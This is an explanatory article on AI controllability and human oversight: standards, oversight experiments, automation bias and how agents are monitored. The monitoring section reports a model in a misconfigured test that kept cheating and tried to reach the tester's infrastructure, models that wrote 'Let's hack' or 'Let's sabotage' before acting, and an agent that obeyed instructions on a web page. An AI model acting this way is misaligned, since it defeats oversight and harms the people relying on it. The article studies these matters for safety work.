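# Controllability of AI systems: supervision, monitoring, alerts and their technical limits

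## What controllability means and where the requirement comes from

The controllability of an AI system is the degree to which someone outside it can see what it is doing and change what it does. An operator who can watch a program work and stop it halfway has far more control than one who learns in the morning what it did overnight. Engineers wanted this property in aircraft and chemical plants long before anyone wanted it in AI. It took shape as a principle for AI developers in 2016 and 2017, in Japan.

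At a meeting of Group of Seven (G7) information and communications ministers in Takamatsu in April 2016, Japan's minister, Sanae Takaichi, presented eight tentative principles for AI research and development. The handout from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, included safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. According to The Japan Times (2016), the eight principles also included "making AI networks controllable by human beings". According to *Towards AI Network Society*, Tsuchiya's 2018 account for the ministry, the other governments accepted Takaichi's proposal that the G7 lead international talks on such guidelines. Later in 2016, the ministry set up an advisory body, the Conference toward AI Network Society, to prepare a fuller text.

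That text is the Conference toward AI Network Society's *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* (2017), dated 28 July. Controllability is the third of its nine principles. Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo chaired the Conference, whose members included academics and executives from NEC, Fujitsu, Hitachi, IBM Japan, Microsoft Japan and Google, so some of the companies the principles would apply to helped to write them. The Conference described its draft as "non-regulatory and non-binding soft law", and stressed in the preface that the guidelines should not be treated as a step towards regulation. In April 2024 the Japanese government merged them with two later sets of guidelines into a single document for businesses, according to *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024), an overview by Japan's communications and economy ministries (MIC and METI). Binding law on human oversight, such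 as the European Union's AI Act, came from elsewhere.

The principle states only that developers "should pay attention to the controllability of AI systems". The comment below it gives the detail, beginning with the Conference's encouragement to carry out verification and validation before a system goes into practical use. *The Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda from an international meeting of AI scientists (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), explains verification with the question "did I build the system right?" and validation with "did I build the right system?" A laboratory or a sandbox, a secure computing environment closed off from the outside world, is a suitable place for the tests. The Conference gave two examples of what to look for. One is reward hacking, in which a system formally reaches its assigned goal without doing what the developer wanted, as a cleaning robot would if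 it hid the dirt. The other is a change in behaviour after release because the system goes on learning.

The Conference's draft defines "AI software" as software that can alter its own outputs or programs during use. Testing before release cannot cover behaviour that the system acquires afterwards, so the comment also covers supervision during use.

### The key sentence in parts

This half of the comment is a single sentence, in which the Conference encouraged developers to pay attention to whether supervision and countermeasures by people or other AI systems "are effective", as far as the technology allows.

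The examples of supervision are "monitoring or warnings". Supervising a system means watching it, judging whether it needs correcting and being ready to correct it. Monitoring covers the watching. A warning passes the result to someone who can act on it. Even when the monitoring works perfectly, a warning can fail because nobody reads it or because the reader has already dismissed many others that day and ignores this one too.

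The Conference listed "system shutdown, cut-off from networks, or repairs" as countermeasures. Shutdown stops the program. Cutting it off from the network leaves it running but unable to reach anything else, which may be better if an engineer wants to find out what went wrong. A repair changes how the system will behave next time. The word "intervention" covers all of these, along with milder acts such as holding a single action until someone has reviewed it.

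The sentence assigns these tasks to "humans or other trustworthy AI systems". If the newspaper summarized the 2016 principle accurately, the mention of AI systems is new, because the earlier version referred only to human beings. The Conference's draft includes no test of trustworthiness, so a developer who assigns one AI system to monitor another has to decide how to judge whether the monitoring system is trustworthy.

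"Effective" is the strictest word in the sentence. A stop button is effective only if it works and somebody can press it in time to make a difference. But the Conference only encouraged developers to "pay attention to whether" the measures are effective, so a developer who checks, finds that they are not, and releases the system anyway has arguably complied.

The draft says developers should do this "to the extent possible" given "the characteristics of the technologies to be adopted". The same qualifier appears in the comments on safety, security, privacy and discrimination, so it is not a special concession about control. It fits one of the basic philosophies at the front of the draft, that guidelines should not hinder research on particular techniques or place an excessive burden on developers. The qualifier can be read either as excusing a developer whose technology is hard to supervise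 or as a reason not to choose that technology in the first place.

### The ISO/IEC definition

The Conference defined AI, developers and users, but not controllability. ISO and IEC, which issue worldwide technical standards, provide an exact definition in the technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024). The specification defines controllability as the property of an AI system that lets a controller intervene in its functioning. A controller is an authorised human or another external agent that applies a control to the system.

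The second definition requires the controller to be authorised and external. Because the controller must be authorised, a thief who takes over a system with a stolen password is not its controller, and obeying anybody's orders is a security flaw that doesn't make a system more controllable. Because the controller must be external, no AI system counts as controlling itself. ISO/IEC treat a controllable AI product as two connected systems, one that does the AI work and one that does the controlling, even if a customer buys them together. The boundary between them is partly a matter of choice. Song and colleagues observe that an external filter on a language model's input can count as part of the system's design or as a control on the system, depending on how one defines the system.

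Under the ISO/IEC specification, a system is controllable if it can represent its states to a controller well enough for the controller to control it, and if it can accept and execute the controller's instructions to move from one state to another.

Control theory has a similar pair of properties, observability and controllability. A system is observable if an engineer can work out its internal state from its inputs and outputs. It is controllable if some input can bring it from any state to any other in finite time. A linear system with *n* state variables, whose state *x* changes under an input *u* as d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu*, is controllable exactly when the matrix [*B*, *AB*, …, *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*] has rank *n*. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025), a review of what oversight and control mean in several fields, cites Rudolf Kalman's 1960 work for the point that controllability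 depends on a known system and sufficient feedback. ISO/IEC use the single term "controllability" for a looser version of both properties. They require only that instructions reach the system and have their intended effect, not that a controller can bring the system into every possible state.

A *control point* is a part of the system's interface where a controller can apply a control, such as a physical switch or a software function. The *span of control* is the set of control points that serve a particular purpose. A *state* is a stage or phase of the system's operation, and a *safe state* neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe. ISO/IEC expressly include uncertain states, so an operator who cannot tell whether a system is safe has to treat it as unsafe.

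An *out of control state* is an unsafe state in which the system "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions". The causes that ISO/IEC list are mundane: a broken communication link, a defect, a shortage of resources or a security problem. A drone that has flown out of radio range is out of control in this sense, even if it is flying steadily. The specification also covers how control passes from one controller to another and what it takes to exercise it.

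### Language models, agents and chains of thought

The 2017 drafters assumed that their definition of AI would apply mainly to narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, but they left room for more general systems in the future. Most of the current debate about control concerns the more general systems.

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs and usually gets its abilities by learning from data. A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, has learned from a vast body of text to predict how a text continues, which is enough for it to answer questions, translate and write computer code. An AI system combines a model with a user interface, filters and other components.

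An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks of many steps with little human input. Song and colleagues give the examples of creating files, taking actions on the web and handing work to other agents. The model writes a command, a surrounding program executes it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. This cycle can continue for hours. Before it answers or acts, a model may also write out its reasoning as text, called its chain of thought. This text gives supervisors something to examine that a machine such as a fuel pump does not, but it is difficult to determine how far the text reflects what actually led to the action.

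Suppose a company sets an agent to tidy its customer database. The agent's state is visible in the log of commands, in the chain of thought and in the database itself. The control points include a stop command, a confirmation prompt before each deletion, the network connection and the password that gives the agent access. For halting the work, the span of control includes all of these except perhaps the prompt, which only holds up one deletion at a time. If the operator halts the agent while it is moving records between tables, some records may be in neither table, so the company is not yet in a safe state. If the program running the agent has frozen and no longer reads the stop command, that part of the system is out of control until someone revokes the password.

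### Controllability and its neighbours

ISO/IEC call controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, which is more accurate than the common use of "controllable" to mean "under human oversight". Controllability is a property of the machine, while human oversight is supervision assigned to people and also depends on factors outside the machine. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for organising such oversight, includes among these factors the competence of the staff and their authority, for instance to halt the system. Oversight fails if an employee has full authority to halt a system that has no means of halting. It probably fails as often because the stop button works but nobody on duty has permission to press it.

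Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight differently. For them, control is operational and happens before or during use, while oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to policy and governance. They call the two together "supervision". Their more important point is that oversight meant to prevent failures always needs some control to act through, since finding a fault after a failure does not prevent that failure.

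Predictability is also distinct from controllability. The best chess programs now beat every human player, and nobody can reliably predict their moves, because anyone who could would play as well as they do. But anyone can control such a program, since the position and the clock are on the screen and closing the window ends the game. The ISO/IEC conditions concern a system's current state and do not require the controller to foresee the next one. Something can also be predictable without being controlled. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the sunrise, which is completely reliable but which humanity does not control.

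In the chess case, the operator can decide when to stop without predicting the system's next action, because nothing bad happens between one glance at the screen and the next. The operator of the database agent has to anticipate what it will do, since deletions can be permanent and the time to intervene is before one happens. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, contrasts older automation, whose output is deterministic and predictable, with AI systems, whose output is probabilistic and depends on context. This difference makes the controller's judgement harder, but it does not make AI uncontrollable.

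Much the same holds for explainability, the degree to which someone can give the reasons for a system's output. ISO/IEC regard controllability as important precisely for systems whose techniques cannot offer full explainability or verifiable behaviour. ERCIM News' *Controllable Artificial Intelligence* goes further and proposes control as a substitute for explanation. It argues that people cannot fully explain their own decisions either, and that society mostly copes by checking whether a decision was roughly right and correcting it if not. On this view, it should be enough to detect when an AI system strays too far from its target or typical behaviour, and then to recalibrate it or shut it down. This is reasonable when mistakes are visible in the system's behaviour, but weaker when only the reason for an act makes it good or bad. For example, an agent may issue the same command to copy a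 customer list whether it intends to back it up or leak it.

Reliability and alignment are the properties that people most easily accept as substitutes for control. A program that has run an office building's heating for ten years without a fault, but accepts no commands, is reliable because it goes on performing as required. It may well be aligned too, if its behaviour and goals are the ones its makers intended. But it is not controllable, because it fails the second ISO/IEC condition.

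A system that works well still needs to be controllable, because people can't be certain about its goals or about what they themselves will want in the future. If they could be certain of both, a switch nobody would ever want to use would add nothing. Ten years of good behavior by a building's heating program is evidence only about the conditions of those ten years. The tenants may also move out, and a program that can't be switched off will go on heating the empty building, exactly as its makers once wanted. Controllability lets people intervene if they were wrong about a system's alignment or have changed their minds about what it should do.

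Controllability does not make alignment unnecessary. A system with bad goals can still stop when its controller tells it to, but this is only enough while the controller is watching. How well a controllable system behaves also depends on the person controlling it. Song and colleagues therefore rely on both how a system is designed and how people control it afterwards.

People can control an AI system without controlling what happens in the world. Chin and colleagues define being in control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they note that people can lose this ability without any AI system gaining it. One of their examples is courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. Every system that produced the evidence might have had an off switch and an operator who chose not to use it. Controllability in the ISO/IEC sense is narrower than being in control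 as Chin and colleagues define it, and it would have helped the courts only if the controllers had wanted to help them.

Speed is the hardest case for the definition. A trading program might display its state and execute every command immediately and without fail, but also place ten thousand orders a second. A human trader who sees it start to buy the wrong shares will still be too late, because noticing the error, deciding what to do and sending the command together take longer than the program needs to lose the money.

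RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter from a professional society for regulatory affairs, separates devices that wait for the user after each task from devices that act by themselves while a user supervises and can intervene. If the user cannot intervene "in a timely fashion", the chapter classifies the device as under "no control". *ISO/IEC 25059*, a quality standard for AI systems, places the timeliness requirement under intervenability, a separate property from user controllability. arc42's *Intervenability* describes the property's purpose as preventing harm by observing the system's state and moving it from an unsafe state to a safe one.

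The ISO/IEC specification on controllability is less explicit. Its introduction describes a handover of control within reasonable time only as the ideal. But its first condition requires a system to represent its states "such that the controller can control the system", and a display that reaches the trader after the money is lost does not do that. On this reading, which seems the better one, a human trader cannot control the trading program, though another program that reacts as fast as it does may be able to. Whether a system is controllable would then depend on who or what the controller is and how quickly that controller can act.

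Fuel injector pumps, an example from Manheim and Homewood, work too quickly for any human to oversee, so designers fix limits in advance and have a program enforce them. This suffices without human oversight only if the designers can formally describe every relevant system and every situation in which the limits have to apply, as they can for a pump. AI agents are also fast, and Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, adds that they can act across many systems at once, so a small mistake spreads quickly. Nobody has a complete list of the situations such an agent may meet. Manheim and Homewood conclude that controls of this kind will be impossible to design where the context shifts or the scope of action is open, at least until someone develops world models that support provable claims about what a system will do.

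## What a human supervisor needs in order to be effective

When designers cannot list in advance every situation a system will meet, they usually have a person supervise it. How much this helps depends on the person as well as the machine, because a stop button is useful only if the supervisor is awake and can tell when to press it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* defines human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using the system for a specific task. Casual observation does not count, because an organisation has to assign someone to oversight and train them for it. The definition also describes oversight as distributed, since the work is often split between several people. They monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law call for it.

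Under this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harm from the system less likely or less severe. A hospital where doctors sign every AI-assisted report can't prove that its oversight works from the signatures alone. It would have to know how many patients would have been harmed without those doctors, which is much harder to find out than whether the reports were signed.

Oversight can reduce harm in three increasingly demanding ways. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person notices that an output is wrong and decides whether to override it. Synergy requires the person to correct wrong outputs and leave right ones alone well enough that human and machine together do better than either would alone. A doctor who overrides an AI tool at random will catch some of its errors but also spoil some of its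 correct answers, and synergy depends on the net effect.

One of the framework's examples is a hospital tool that examines CT scans of the head for acute bleeding, highlights suspicious areas and gives a probability. A radiologist reviews the scan and the tool's output, then makes the diagnosis. Oversight has three layers. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an error in the AI-generated report on one patient. In the systemic layer, a clinical safety officer studies results over days or weeks and may discover that the tool's performance has drifted and that developers need to retrain it. In the compliance layer, a compliance officer enforces regulations and contracts, for instance by using patient reports to demand retraining. A radiologist who finds one missed bleed can help that patient but cannot tell whether the tool has started to miss bleeds in general, a pattern the safety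 officer can detect only after several misses.

Dividing oversight between people creates a risk that nobody does it. When the researchers applied their framework to hiring, they found two official overseers, each of whom might have left the job to the other.

### Four conditions

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person overseeing a system is effective if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The reasoning is that people can reliably avert a risk only if some action would avert it, they can perform that action, they know about the risk and the action, and they want to avert the risk.

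*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Suppose a factory worker sees a robot arm swinging towards a colleague and immediately hits the stop button, but the button is broken and the arm keeps moving. She knew what to do, wanted to do it and did it, but she lacked causal power. Sterz and colleagues call a control like this button a pseudo-option.

*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would achieve. A member of a university admissions committee might have the power to overrule an AI tool's ranking of applicants and be eager to correct unfair rankings, but see only names and final scores. She would then have no way to find out if the tool had marked down everyone from a particular school.

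*Self-control* is the ability to decide on any available course of action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. Someone whose mind has wandered also soon loses track of what the vehicles are doing, so this example involves a lack of knowledge as well as a lack of self-control. A clearer example is an overseer who sees a collision coming, knows which button to press and wants to press it, but freezes.

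A supervisor has *fitting intentions* when their aims suit the role. A racist who oversees the admissions tool may have all the power, knowledge and self-control the job requires, but use them to overwrite the high rankings of people of colour. A more ordinary case is a personnel manager who must both hire the best candidates and guard against unfairness in the hiring software. If she can only correct an unfair result by interviewing people who look weaker on paper, her two duties conflict.

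Sterz and colleagues treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as exactly the conditions for moral responsibility. They therefore equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If they are right, an organisation that makes its overseer ineffective by withholding power or information also loses the right to hold that person responsible.

All four conditions can be met to different degrees, and how much is enough depends on the job. A factory robot may need a stop button, while an admissions committee may only need to be able to disregard its tool's output and report the problem to the supplier. Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much effectiveness a given context requires, so an auditor can use the conditions as a good checklist but cannot tell from them whether supervision is adequate.

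### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of oversight often describe a person's role by its relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A human is *in the loop* when the system waits for that person at some point in the cycle, *on the loop* when the system acts without waiting but the person watches and can step in, and *out of the loop* when nobody can step in before the system acts. With the database agent from the previous section, an employee who approves each deletion is in the loop, one who watches the log and can stop the agent is on the loop, and one who reads the log the next morning is out of the loop.

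*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines "human in the loop" broadly, as an approach in which people take part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. The paper traces the term to three traditions. In aviation the human is there to prevent unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning to supply responses that developers can use for further training. The user of an AI agent now fills all three roles at once, while also trying to get work done. Developers who train on an inattentive user's approvals may reinforce whatever that user failed to notice.

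Psychologists also use "out of the loop" to describe a state of mind. An operator who has watched a machine for a long time loses *situation awareness*, the perception and understanding of what is going on, and performs badly when suddenly called on to act. Someone who clicks "approve" four hundred times without reading is out of the loop in this sense, even though they formally approve each decision.

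### Why human oversight often fails

The case against relying on human overseers is older than modern AI. Put as an argument, it runs roughly as follows:

1. When a machine takes over a task, the person who used to do it ends up watching the machine.
2. People cannot keep watching effectively for something that rarely happens.
3. People lose skills they do not use, including the skills they would need to judge the machine and take over from it.
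4. People tend to accept what a machine recommends, and when they do overrule it, they often overrule it in the wrong cases.
5. So a person who oversees a machine will often miss its failures or respond to them badly.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks, covers most of what a human supervisor needs. Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Much of this remaining work is monitoring. Citing vigilance studies from around 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention to a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the basic monitoring, and someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers sometimes try to enforce attention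 by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge also described how operators lose skill. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a minimum of actions, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice in an emergency, when something unusual is wrong and the job calls for more skill than normal. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that those who controlled a plant by hand might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system doesn't have that time. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators,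 whom later generations could not replace. *Keeping an Eye on AI* cites a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues on a similar risk in medicine, that doctors who use AI in colonoscopies lose skill.

Bainbridge also pointed out that monitoring an automatic controller can be "an impossible task" even for a perfectly alert and practised operator. Engineers install the controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If a computer makes fully specified decisions faster than a person can, and weighs more factors, the person cannot check them in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

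The evidence on deference comes mainly from *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021). Green collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and found that they relied on human oversight by restricting decisions made "solely" by machines, preserving human discretion, or demanding "meaningful" oversight. He then compared these approaches with research on how people behave. *Automation bias*, the tendency to defer to an automated system and scrutinise less, leads people to miss problems when the system gives no alert and to follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

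American judges frequently overrule algorithms that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. They mostly do so to detain people the algorithm would have released, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. One would expect people who cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one to overrule too much in some cases and defer too much in others.

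The argument is strong, but not all of its premises apply equally well to AI agents. The half-hour limit applies to a screen on which very little happens. An agent's screen is usually full, and Mitchell and colleagues describe a user who faces more intermediate steps than anyone could meaningfully review, and who is therefore more likely to be overwhelmed than bored. The loss of skill and the tendency to defer seem to apply better, because neither depends on boredom. The conclusion is also qualified by "often", and there are exceptions. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Still, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review written three decades after Bainbridge, found that her ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

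### Experiments on supervisors

The largest collection of experiments on people working with AI predates today's AI agents. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a supervisor does.

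On average, the human-AI combinations did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both where people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from a single study. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgment.

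If that is right, human review adds least to the most capable AI systems, which weakens the case for using a final human reviewer to achieve synergy. The case for human supervision in handover and error detection is less affected, because a team that makes a few more small mistakes than the AI alone might still avoid a rare disaster. Average accuracy would not show that benefit.

Two experiments from 2026 come closer to the job of supervising an agent. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an error that the supplied checks caught, and in two it contained a silent error that they missed. Although participants were told that the checks covered only basic functionality, they fixed just 28 of 71 silent errors. In 34 of the other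 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the participants did some checking beyond what the task required. But in 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to "check" its own code. In 40 cases they examined something relevant to the requirements, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that exposed the error. In five cases they had that evidence but did not see what it meant. One program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have revealed the error, because the total should have been zero, but someone had to think of refunds first. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the participants had causal power and good intentions but lacked epistemic access, and their confidence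 ratings suggest that they did not know they lacked it.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry each supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action, a second decided only on actions that an AI reviewer referred to them, and a third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and access to private information.

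The first group blocked about 60% of the overreaching actions, the second 54% and the third 40%. The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that came back to them. The AI reviewer had referred all seven overreaching actions to every person in the second group, so if approving them was a mistake, it was entirely a human one. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control.

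Some of those approvals were probably sensible. For example, 88% of the first group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many travellers would have appreciated. Letting it read private messages, as a third of that group did, is harder to defend. The rule-writers' low score also calls for some caution, because Yan recruited extra people directly into that group after random assignment had ended.

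*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compared how people fare on websites designed to manipulate them when they work alone and when they oversee an agent that operates the screen. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), overseeing such an agent helps people avoid the manipulation, but it also narrows their attention and adds to their mental load.

All of these are laboratory results, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises most empirical work on oversight for using artificial checking tasks. One of Dissanayake's participants said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that more serious ones would have got more checking. That may be true, but real work also has deadlines. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they grew less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review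 when they were in a hurry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, which some did to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. On balance, the field evidence gives little reason to think that the laboratory results are too pessimistic.

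### Training, interfaces and incentives

The most natural response is to train operators better. Bainbridge suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, giving them regular practice on a simulator. She acknowledged that simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of. She also concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

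Training seems to help. Green concludes that it reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who encounter a system's errors in training become better at spotting them later. In Dissanayake's experiment, participants saw the true results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often in the second round, but they recognised more of the errors. Practice may explain part of the gain, and their overconfidence did not measurably fall. The benefit of seeing a failure may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between, though that second figure is based on six people. Subject knowledge also mattered, with advanced programmers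 fixing 57% of the silent errors and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Others would rather change the interface, most often by having the AI explain its recommendations, but this has worked poorly. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to the performance of human-AI teams. Green cites studies in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more.

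Interfaces that change the order or the form of the decision look more promising. According to Green, people make better use of an algorithm if they must make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion, although Sterz and colleagues add that people are less willing to accept such a system. Sterz and colleagues also describe a method in which the machine offers a short list of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. If the list has only one answer, the machine goes ahead with it. Otherwise a person chooses from the list, and in certain tasks this has raised accuracy.

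Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add friction at strategic points so that users have to stop and think, and want employers to rotate overseers, teach them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skills. These proposals follow sensibly from the research on attention, but their position paper does not test them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on the psychology of work, argues for making the job motivating and meaningful. It suggests that overseers with satisfying jobs are more likely to have fitting intentions, though this too is more a hope than a finding.

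Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, object to all remedies of this kind. They extend Bainbridge's idea of irony, a solution that enlarges the problem, to the training, procedures and design that safety engineers rely on. The operator's log, for example, was meant to hold the operator's attention but became one more thing to do without thinking. An extra confirmation screen can easily have the same effect.

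Finally, supervisors need incentives that favor careful review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* notes that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. Employers who want careful review could start by not penalizing it. Sterz and colleagues expect overseers to be more attentive when they must answer for their decisions. But if overseers have to file a report when they override the system and not when they agree with it, some will stop overriding it.

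Green would shift the incentives to the people who buy the systems. Under his proposal, a government agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in a decision, with evidence that the people overseeing it can do so effectively. The public would then have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm. Green does not show that this would work in practice, but it rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, which at present can assume that its overseers are effective until an accident shows otherwise.

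### Blame without power

Green wants to move the burden mainly because of who gets blamed when something goes wrong. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The three companies behind the technology and the police chief all blamed the people who had used it. The chief called the case "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers deserve some of the blame because they could have investigated more carefully. But the chief and the companies, not the officers, had chosen to equip the department with a tool that was nearly always wrong.

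*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to responsibility with no power at all. In it, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each time, they had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions on the screen or reject them all. For some participants, an AI system greyed out all but four, two or one of the actions as unsafe. Those left with one action made the best decisions, because the AI always left the right one in the first nine situations. In the tenth, every action was set up to fail, and these participants also felt less responsible for the crash.

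People with two actions to choose from felt about as responsible as people with six, but they made no better decisions. A company could therefore make its overseers feel responsible by adding a second action, whether or not it was useful. Faas and colleagues warn designers against this kind of pseudo-choice.

Suppose a delivery company hires one of these participants to do this work with real drones. The software leaves her only one action, she presses the button within her seven seconds, and the drone comes down on a parked car. The company's records name her as the human who made the final decision. By Sterz and colleagues' definition, she was not morally responsible for the crash, because she could not have prevented it. The people who chose the software and set the time limit could have.

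## What can be monitored in an AI system

The drone operator could judge the drone only by what her screen showed her, and someone else had designed the screen. Other supervisors are limited in the same way, because what they notice depends on which traces a system leaves and which of those they are allowed to read.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading AI models before their release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it when it does something undesirable.

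OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives a definition of monitorability that is easier to turn into a measurement: the ability of a monitor to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. A monitor is any person or program that examines the evidence, during the work or afterwards. The property may be bad, such as cheating, or harmless, such as using a particular hint.

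On this definition, monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the agent. The same agent may be easy to follow for a strong monitor that reads everything but opaque to a weak one that sees only the final answer. Calling a system "monitorable" therefore means little without specifying who is monitoring it, what evidence they have and what they are looking for. Monitorability is also only part of controllability, because a program that is easy to follow may still have no mechanism for stopping it.

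A monitor can examine an AI system's external actions, its chain of thought, its internal activations and the messages it exchanges with other agents.

### External actions

Logs record an agent's commands and their results, and ordinary security tools record network connections, logins and changes to files. A monitor can check these records against fixed rules, or a language model can be instructed to look for problems in them.

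AI systems cause harm through their actions, and a monitor can recognise many harmful actions without any insight into the model's reasoning. AISI once ran a hacking test that was impossible to solve because it was misconfigured. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own test infrastructure. The attempt did no damage and leaked nothing.

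Actions are much weaker evidence of purpose, as the copied customer list showed. A plan can also consist of steps that each look ordinary, such as installing software, opening an account or sending a file. A monitor that reads the log afterwards is too late to prevent the actions, while one that reviews each command before it runs has to judge it without seeing the later steps that make its purpose clear.

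### The chain of thought

The usual monitor for a chain of thought is another language model, which reads the text and flags suspicious passages. The operator can then block the agent's next action, substitute a safer one or look more closely. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) cites models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. A more useful example is the agent that wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The bank's log would show only a transfer, while the reasoning gives an investigator the most important fact, that the agent had taken orders from text on a web page.

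OpenAI attributes such incriminating text to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error process developers use to train reasoning models by rewarding good results. The reward usually depends on the final answer and not on the reasoning before it, so training favors whatever text helps the model reach the answer and puts little pressure on the model to make that text presentable.

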